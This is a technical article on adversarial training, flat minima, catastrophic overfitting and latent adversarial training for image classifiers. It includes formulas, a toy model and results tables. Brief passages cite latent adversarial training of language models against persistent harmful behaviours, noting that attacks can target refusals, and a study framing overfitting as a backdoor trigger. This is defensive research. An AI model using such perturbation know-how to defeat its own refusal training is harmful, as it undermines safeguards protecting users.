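# Adversarial training in feature space, loss stability and flat minima

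## Perturbing inputs, hidden features and weights

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do little damage to its answers. Flatness-seeking training does the same for small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial training grew out of the discovery, in the 2010s, that image classifiers make confident mistakes on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The search for flat minima, which has usually aimed for better accuracy on new, unaltered data, is older. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, trace it to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1995.

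Adversarial training and methods that seek flat minima both look for a network whose error stays low under small changes, to the input in adversarial training and to the weights in flat-minima methods. A third option is to change the network's hidden features, which are the numbers its internal layers compute on the way from input to answer. It is hard to say whether stability under one of these changes is the same property as stability under another, and the question first requires some definitions.

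### One small classifier

Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, cats and ships among them. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a standard one as their main example: ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each photograph reaches the network as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. All the layers but the last turn $x$ into a list of 512 hidden features, $h = \varphi(x)$, and $\varphi$ is the feature extractor. The last layer is a table of weights $w$ with ten rows of 512 entries. Multiplying it by $h$ gives ten scores, one per class, and a fixed function $g$, the softmax, converts the scores into ten probabilities that add up to one. So the whole network is

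$$f(x) = g(w\,\varphi(x)).$$

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) use the same split in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* and note that most neural networks fit it. The split can also come at an earlier layer, or before the first layer, in which case $\varphi$ leaves the input unchanged and the features are the input itself. In this section, $w$ means the weights of the layer after the split in formulas that show the split, and all the network's weights in formulas that do not.

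Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. If an image shows a cat and the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its first derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. A gradient always belongs to some set of variables. The cat picture has one gradient with respect to its 3,072 colour values, another with respect to the 512 hidden features and a third with respect to the weights, and these point in directions that live in different spaces altogether. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the loss curves. For a small change $v$ to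 the weights,

$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top} v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v,$$

where $L$ is the average loss over the training examples. At a minimum the gradient term vanishes and only curvature is left. A step of length $\rho$ along the most steeply curved direction then raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\rho^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Some authors call $\lambda$ itself the sharpness. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, do so for adversarially trained networks, computing $H$ on perturbed examples that they hold fixed while the weights vary.

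A change is small if its norm, a measure of a vector's length, is at most a chosen radius. All the points within that radius of a centre form a norm ball. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is ordinary length, and the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the size of the largest single entry. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value shift by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An adversarial example is a picture inside the ball around an original picture that the network misclassifies, although it classifies the original correctly.

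### How far the loss can rise

That definition of an adversarial example counts only perturbations that flip the label. Suppose a perturbation cuts the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other class gets above 0.35. The label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92. Walter and colleagues therefore use a graded definition, in which a network is robust at an example if no perturbation within a given radius raises the loss by more than a given tolerance. A large enough rise still implies misclassification. With ten classes, a rise of more than $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ means that the true class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher one.

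Loss stability, as the term is used here, follows this graded version: it is a matter of the largest rise in loss within a stated radius, and the smaller that rise, the more stable the network. One can ask for it in three places. For a perturbation $\delta$ of the input, with radius $\epsilon$, the largest rise is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

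For a perturbation $u$ of the hidden features, with radius $\tau$, it is

$$\max_{\|u\|\le\tau}\ \ell\big(g(w(\varphi(x)+u)),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

And for a perturbation $v$ of the weights, with radius $\rho$, it is

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ L(w+v)-L(w).$$

The last expression uses the average loss $L$ because changing the weights affects the loss on every example. Foret and colleagues call this same expression sharpness.

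The three radii are not comparable, because a radius of 0.1 is a distance in colour values in the first formula, in activations in the second and in weights in the third, and converting one into another requires further argument. A claim that a network is "stable" therefore means little unless it specifies what is perturbed and by how much. Distance can be awkward to measure even within a single space. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) observes that one norm suits pixels well because they all take similar ranges of values, whereas each hidden neuron may have a different range. Rescaling to account for this made no clear difference to the paper's results. Weights vary in size from layer to layer, so *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) limits the perturbation of each layer to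 a fixed fraction of that layer's norm.

### Two meanings of "feature space"

The three spaces are harder to tell apart because the literature uses "feature space" for two of them. In much applied work, a "feature" is a variable that the classifier receives. In *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) train networks to recognise Higgs boson decays from quantities such as the mass and momentum of a spray of particles. Their "feature-space attacks" alter those quantities, in contrast to their "weight-space attacks". Security researchers use the term similarly. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) use a map $\varphi$ to turn an Android app into a vector of numbers. They call the space of these vectors the feature space and reserve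 "input space" for the apps themselves. Their $\varphi$ is thus typically applied before the classifier, although their definition also admits features that a network computes internally.

Petzka and colleagues instead use "feature space" to mean the space of hidden features $\varphi(x)$ inside the network. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) uses the phrase in the same way. Its attack perturbs the internal values of an encoder and decodes the result into a natural-looking picture. The paper contrasts this approach with attacks on pixels. The phrase is sometimes used more loosely. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), Zhang, He and colleagues describe adversarial weight perturbation as adding perturbations to examples and "feature space", but the method perturbs the examples and the weights.

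From here on, "input space" means the space of the raw variables that the network receives, and "hidden features" means the activations of an internal layer, even where a cited paper uses other terms. "Flatness" and "sharpness" always concern the weights, although *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) defines flatness around an input, using the largest input gradient in a ball around it.

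### Two objectives

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered examples, the clean loss. Adversarial training replaces each term of that average with its worst case. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, written here for $n$ training examples, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

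The subscript on $f_w$ denotes the weights, and the quantity being minimised is the robust loss. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so attack algorithms approximate it by gradient ascent on the input. Casper and colleagues also give the objective for latent adversarial training, which differs only in that it perturbs the hidden features, replacing $x_i+\delta_i$ with $\varphi(x_i)+u_i$.

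Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the best-known flatness-seeking method, has the objective

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

to which Foret and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights. Here too a gradient step stands in for the exact maximum.

The two formulas look alike, but the maximum is in a different position. In adversarial training it is inside the sum, so each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures gets its own worst-case perturbation. In SAM it is outside the sum, so a single $v$ has to serve for all 50,000. A change to the weights that raises the loss on cats may well lower it on ships, and then it may not raise the average loss by much. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* calls the first kind of worst case local and the second global. Its method uses both, and it warns that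 the two maximisations cannot be swapped.

Published formulas sometimes blur this distinction. Zhang and colleagues write SAM with the average outside the maximum, which would give every example its own weight perturbation. Practice lies between the two versions, since Foret and colleagues compute one perturbation per batch, or per part of a batch when several processors share the work. The distinction matters because later arguments turn a perturbation of one picture's features into a perturbation of the weights, and a weight change that works for one picture may not work for another.

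A second asymmetry is that adversarial training minimises the loss over the weights and maximises it over the inputs, whereas training against weight perturbations does both over the same parameters. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) notes that this makes the problem less straightforward to set up and solve.

### Stable in one space, fragile in another

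A toy model shows that a classifier's loss can be stable when one of the input, hidden features or weights is perturbed, but less stable when another is. The model has two classes, one pixel $x$, one hidden feature $h = ax$ and one final weight $w$. The score for the true class is $wh$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-wh})$. One version has $a = 10$ and $w = 0.3$, and the other has $a = 1$ and $w = 3$. Since $wa = 3$ in both, they give the same output for every input, and their loss at $x = 1$ is 0.049. Their stability at this point can be compared by perturbing $x$, $h$ and $w$ separately by up to 0.1 and calculating the largest rise in loss in each case.

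| Version | Input $x$ moves | Hidden feature $h$ moves | Final weight $w$ moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 10$, $w = 0.3$ | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.078 |
| $a = 1$, $w = 3$ | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The first version is very stable to changes in its hidden feature and much less stable to changes in its weight, while the reverse is true of the second. Both are equally stable to changes in the input because they compute the same function. Real networks can also compute the same function with different weights. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) concludes more generally that flatness in weight space is not intrinsic to the function a network computes, because rewriting the weights can make the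 same function look arbitrarily flat or sharp.

Evidence from trained networks suggests that stability to input perturbations and stability to hidden-feature perturbations can differ even with sensible radii, so the mismatch in the toy example is not just a result of badly chosen units. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks. They scaled the radius at each layer to the distance that adversarial images moved that layer's activations, so the units were not arbitrary. Accuracy under attack was generally lower at the hidden layers than at the input, both on CIFAR-10 and on the other image datasets they tried.

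Their explanation is based on how much each part of a network can stretch a displacement. If $\varphi$ stretches it by a factor of at most $L_{\varphi}$, and the layers after $\varphi$ by at most $L_{g}$, the whole network stretches it by at most $L_{\varphi}L_{g}$. The network is therefore stable if both parts are. But it can also be stable when one of its parts is not, and adversarial training at the input tests only the whole network.

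Published results differ on whether training for stability to either input or weight perturbations also gives stability to the other. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) finds a correlation of 0.85 between robustness and flatness in weight space across a large set of adversarially trained networks. Walter and colleagues prove that flatness protects a network only in a limited neighbourhood of the inputs where it is measured, and they find adversarial examples in very flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the flatness of the robust loss and the second starts from the flatness of the clean loss.

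## How adversarial training keeps the loss low around each input

The success of adversarial training depends on how well it searches for the worst perturbation. The search runs for every picture at every training step, so it has to use little compute, and it relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's colour values. We can also use this gradient to explain how training changes the network and why the version that uses the least compute sometimes fails completely.

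### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of pictures and the current weights, which stay fixed while the search runs. The simplest search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the input gradient once and moves every colour value by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss despite its name, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

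$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back onto the ball. If a colour value is more than $\epsilon$ from its original, projection under the maximum norm clips it to the nearest allowed value.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and took seven steps of size 2 from a random point in the ball. Suppose a colour value is 120 and the random start moves it to 123. If the gradient for that value stays positive, the first two steps raise it to 125 and then 127. The third would raise it to 129, but the projection cuts it to 128, where it stays for the remaining steps.

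The training loop then treats the perturbed picture as an ordinary example and takes a gradient step on the weights. It holds the perturbation fixed during this step, even though different weights would have led to a different perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not hold here, because deep ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the robust loss fall steadily during training.

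They also checked whether the search gets stuck at poor local maxima by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations but at very similar losses, without extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated points of higher loss could still exist where a gradient-based search does not reach them. Any measured robustness is therefore an optimistic estimate that a better attack can only lower. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of test pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

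### What the objective penalises

A Taylor expansion in the input shows what the network has to change for the robust loss to fall. Write $q$ for the input gradient and $H_x$ for the Hessian with respect to the input, as opposed to the Hessian in the weights. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\approx \ell(f(x),y)+q^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_x\,\delta .$$

In the linear term, colour value $j$ contributes $q_j\delta_j$, which is at most $\epsilon|q_j|$, with equality when $\delta_j=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(q_j)$. This is the FGSM step, so FGSM solves the linear problem exactly. The largest linear rise is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, $\epsilon\|q\|_1$. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the maximum norm, meaning that it is the largest value of $q^{\top}\delta$ over a maximum-norm ball of radius one. The Euclidean norm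 is its own dual, so for a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ the largest linear rise is $\epsilon\|q\|_2$.

With $s=\operatorname{sign}(q)$, the loss at the FGSM point is approximately

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\epsilon\|q\|_1+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,s^{\top}H_x\,s .$$

Adversarial training thus behaves like ordinary training with two added terms, one for the slope of the loss around each picture and one for its curvature along the attack direction. Even a gentle slope matters because a picture has so many colour values. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 picture have an average size of 0.01, then $\|q\|_1$ is about 31, and within a radius of 8/255 the linear term can raise the loss by 0.96. A rise of that size cuts the probability of the true class by more than half.

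Keeping the worst-case loss low also protects against random noise. Rothen and colleagues point out that no perturbation inside the ball gives a higher loss than the worst one, so the average loss under any noise confined to the ball can't be higher either. But a network can have low loss under random noise and still have no defence against an attack of the same size. If every gradient entry in the example has size 0.01 and noise shifts each colour value up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The linear change in loss is then typically about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the adversarial rise.

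### Penalising slope and curvature directly

If slope and curvature are what matter, a training method could penalise them without running an attack. Early methods penalised only the input gradient. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) judged that these methods either had not given significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been thoroughly tested. A small gradient is a weak guarantee because the loss can be flat at the image and steep a short distance away.

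In their own study, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and compared the curvature of the loss, given by the eigenvalues of $H_x$, before and after. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which makes exact second derivatives uninformative, so they measured how much the gradient changed over a finite distance. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the curvature. As a result, the single-step FGSM attack was nearly as effective as twenty steps of PGD. At a radius of 4/255, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

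They also derived a safe distance. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that causes a misclassification and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H_x$. Under the quadratic approximation, a perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ raises the loss by at most $\|q\|_2\,r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ shows that no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\|q\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|q\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

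can fool the network. With a slope of 1 and $c=1$, the safe distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero and 0.5 when the curvature is 4.

Their penalty, curvature regularisation (CURE), is the squared change in the input gradient over a short distance along the gradient's sign direction. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning with it, a ResNet-18 reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.4% and 43.7%, and ordinary training 94.9% and 0.0%. A network can therefore get most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples. This is good evidence that low curvature is a cause of robustness, though CURE's accuracy under attack is still about seven points below that of adversarial training.

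Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went after everything beyond the linear term at once. They measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the ball,

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f(x),y)-q^{\top}\delta\big| ,$$

and noted that the change in loss at any $\delta$ is at most $|q^{\top}\delta|+\gamma$. No quadratic approximation is involved here. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds both terms to the clean loss, evaluating them at the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. Finding that perturbation still takes a gradient search, but a short one. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, training was five times faster than adversarial training and gave 47% accuracy under a strong attack of radius 4/255.

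They also retrained the rival methods using one wide residual network for CIFAR-10, which is fairer than comparing numbers from separate papers. The stronger attack in this table tries every wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

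Adversarial training does better than LLR under the weaker attack, but it loses eight points under the stronger one, while LLR loses three. Part of the adversarially trained network's apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, in which the weaker attack followed misleading gradients and missed adversarial examples that existed.

More recent work keeps the attack and changes the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, moved the expansion from the colour values to the ten scores that the network computes just before the softmax. Let $z$ be the scores for the clean picture and $z'$ those for the perturbed one. As a function of the scores, the cross-entropy is convex and its Hessian has a norm of at most one half, whatever the network. It follows that

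$$\ell(z')\le \ell(z)+(z'-z)^{\top}\nabla_z\ell(z)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2 .$$

This inequality has no neglected terms, and the gradient in it takes almost no computation because it is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. You and Lee minimise the right-hand side instead of the left. They tested the trained models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. On a ResNet-18, the new loss raised the robust accuracy of ten-step PGD training from 48.33% to 49.91%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.53% to 80.24%. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was also generally smaller.

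However, the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack supplies, not the rest of the ball. When You and Lee combined it with single-step training from a random start, robust accuracy dropped from 43.34% to 38.48%, which they attribute to the poor adversarial examples that the single-step attack often produces.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training needs two gradient computations per step, while seven-step PGD needs eight, so it saves considerable computation on a large dataset. But it long had a reputation for not working. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) traced this to a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the training attack but not to stronger ones.

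Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the event in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5% on average, so FGSM had been an excellent substitute for PGD.

The Taylor expansion shows how this can happen. FGSM evaluates the loss only at the end of the full step. Training can lower the loss there by reducing the slope, as intended, or by making the curvature term so negative that the loss rises and falls again before the step ends. Suppose the slope term is 10 and the curvature term is −10. Moving a fraction $t$ of the full step then raises the loss by $10t-10t^2$, which is zero at the end of the step but 2.5 halfway along. With ten classes, a rise of 2.5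 guarantees a misclassification because it exceeds $\ln 10$. PGD takes shorter steps, so it can stop near the peak.

Measurements fit this explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. This cosine is 1 when the loss is linear, and it dropped sharply at the collapse. Qin and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was on the order of 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and 0.1 with four or more. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of various lengths. The network had been trained at 8/255, and its accuracy was high against steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, with lower loss than the original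 image, appear before the collapse.

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. Their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255 show how narrow the margin is:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
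| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They thought the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed, and their experiments are persuasive. They forced PGD to use only the corners of the ball, where every colour value moves by the full radius, and this did not reduce robust accuracy (50.64% against 50.48%). They also showed that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and a shorter perturbation stays where the linear approximation is good. Plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%) when both stopped before any collapse.

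This also explains why the random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. At a radius of 10/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion still got 0% robust accuracy with it, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps input gradients within the ball aligned. It prevents the collapse at larger radii too, but it loses the speed advantage over multi-step training. In You and Lee's timings, it took 3.02 hours, against 2.34 for ten-step PGD training, and was less robust.

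Teymourian and colleagues measure the curvature of the loss with little extra computation. The attack already computes the input gradient at its starting point, and the weight update can provide a second one at the perturbed image. When the two gradients begin to differ, the loss is curving, and in their experiments this difference appeared before the collapse was visible in the accuracies. They use the same two gradients to set the step size. When the loss curves downwards along the attack direction, the quadratic approximation peaks at a step of $\|q\|_1/|s^{\top}H_x s|$, and any longer step overshoots the peak. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, their method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, an earlier remedy that uses stronger noise.

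They attribute the collapse to perturbations of fixed size and direction, which suggests that variety in the perturbations matters. Their ablation gives this only modest support. Removing the random sampling of step sizes changed PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature-based step size cut it to 17.23%. Choosing the right step size seems to matter far more than randomizing it.

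Two other explanations, both compatible with the geometric one, describe what changes inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the training perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden patterns in backdoor attacks.

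Two studies of the weights bear most directly on how input stability relates to flatness. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) randomly perturbed the weights of individual layers before, during and after a collapse. The early layers were the least sensitive to perturbation at first, but they changed soonest and most, becoming very sharp. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points, which suggests that the false robustness depended on a small set of large weights. Accuracy under PGD recovered only to 2.65%, so those weights were only part of the problem. As a remedy, the paper proposes perturbing the weights adversarially during training, most strongly in the early layers.

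In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then tested the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss, computed on fresh single-step examples at each point, changed by at most 7.5%, yet the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. The loss under the training attack is therefore nearly flat along this line in weight space, even though the network loses most of its stability to input perturbations. This is consistent with the sharpness that Lin and colleagues found, because a loss can be flat along one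 line and steep in most other directions.

A flat training loss does not push the optimiser back towards the robust weights, so Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out pictures drops by more than eight points. The underlying single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

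### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' large network scored 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The accuracy of a smaller ResNet-18 trained by You and Lee fell further, from 94.64% to 81.53%.

Part of the reason is that some useful evidence is fragile. For example, a faint texture that shifts colour values by 3 steps may usually indicate a cat. It helps on clean pictures, but an attacker who can change every value by up to 8 steps can erase or even reverse it. A network that relies on the texture has a steep loss in that direction, so adversarial training pushes it to stop using the texture. The network's capacity also matters, because a boundary that keeps whole balls on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates single points.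 Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training sometimes assigned every picture to the same class. The same trade-off explains why clean accuracy rose during Pan's collapse, when the training attack had stopped working and the network was in effect learning from clean pictures again.

Robust accuracies are hard to compare across papers because training schedules differ. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote, therefore fixes the architectures and training settings and bars extra or synthetic data. Under its rules, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 reaches 44.33% under AutoAttack after standard PGD training. PGD training with other settings reached 48.33% in You and Lee's experiments, and this difference is larger than most of those between competing methods. Pan reports 50.45% for single-step training with the reset. Larger networks and additional data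 give higher accuracies on CIFAR-10, but these results are typical of the method itself, with about half the pictures still classified correctly under attack. The best multi-step result in the comparison, 50.49%, comes from PGD training with averaged weights. Averaging adds about six points of robustness to input perturbations, although it comes from work on finding wider minima in weight space and leaves the attack on the inputs unchanged.

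## Adversarial training on hidden features

Latent adversarial training moves the attack of ordinary adversarial training inside the network. Pick a layer, and let $\varphi$ stand for everything up to that layer and $G$ for everything after it, so that $f(x)=G(\varphi(x))$. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|u_i\|\le\tau}\ \ell\big(G(\varphi(x_i)+u_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $w$ includes the weights on both sides of the split. A training step works as it does for inputs, except that the search for $u_i$, usually by PGD, runs only through the layers after $\varphi$. Attacking a late layer therefore takes less computation than attacking the input.

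For a small Euclidean radius, the largest rise in loss is about $\tau\|p\|_2$, where $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden features. The chain rule connects $p$ to the input gradient $q$:

$$q = J^{\top}p .$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $\varphi$, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each input value. Latent training makes $p$ smaller. The input gradient also shrinks only if $J$ does not grow, and nothing in the objective prevents $J$ from growing.

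### Where to attack, how far and towards what

Researchers choose which layer to attack by trying several, because no theory determines the choice. On CIFAR-10, Kumari and colleagues found that robustness rose with the depth of the attacked layer up to a point, then fell. Casper and colleagues chose the output of the last convolutional stage in an image network and an early layer in language models. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) usually got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own radius.

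The choice of norm seems to matter less. Kumari and colleagues used the maximum norm, and switching to the Euclidean norm lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 53.84% to 53.46%. Most work on language models uses the Euclidean norm.

The radius is harder to justify, and Casper and colleagues concede that it is difficult to interpret. They ran experiments at many radii and compared the trade-offs. Kumari and colleagues instead set the radius by how far input attacks move the features and update it during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, express it as a fraction of the average size of the vectors they perturb.

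The objective above describes an untargeted attack, which makes the correct answer less likely without favouring any particular wrong one. A targeted attack looks for the perturbation that makes a chosen bad answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

$$\min_{\|u\|\le\tau}\ \ell\big(G(\varphi(x)+u),\,\tilde y\big).$$

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks push in the same direction. A language model can be wrong in many ways, so an untargeted attack can raise the loss on a refusal by turning it into gibberish, which is harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training worked about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

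### Inflated activations

A fixed radius has a loophole. Suppose training multiplies every hidden feature by $c$ and divides the next layer's weights $w$ by $c$. The next layer then computes

$$\frac{w}{c}\big(c\,\varphi(x)+u\big)=w\,\varphi(x)+\frac{w\,u}{c}.$$

The network's outputs on unperturbed inputs stay the same, but a perturbation of length $\tau$ now has the effect that one of length $\tau/c$ had before. For large $c$, the latent robust loss falls almost to the clean loss, but the network is no more robust to input perturbations. The toy classifier with one hidden feature $h=ax$ already showed this effect when $a$ rose from 1 to 10. With $a=100$ and the final weight reduced to match, moving $h$ by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.0001.

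Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, saw this danger when they perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network's first layer converts words. They normalised the embeddings by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation, both weighted by word frequency. The network then gains nothing by making all its embeddings larger.

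Scaling the radius with the features also works, since a radius of $c\tau$ cancels the division by $c$. Kumari and colleagues' radius scales this way because an attack on the input also moves inflated features $c$ times as far. A radius fixed before training does not scale, although activations probably grow little during a short fine-tuning run.

### Image and text classifiers

Kumari and colleagues started with networks already adversarially trained on inputs. They fine-tuned these for one to five epochs on a weighted sum of the loss under input attacks and the loss under PGD attacks on one hidden layer (layer 11 for CIFAR-10). The comparison networks received extra fine-tuning on input attacks alone. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under PGD attacks on the input, with a radius of 8/255 (0.3 for MNIST) and 8 to 40 steps, depending on the dataset.

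| Dataset | Robust accuracy, input attacks only | Robust accuracy, with feature attacks | Clean accuracy, input attacks only | Clean accuracy, with feature attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
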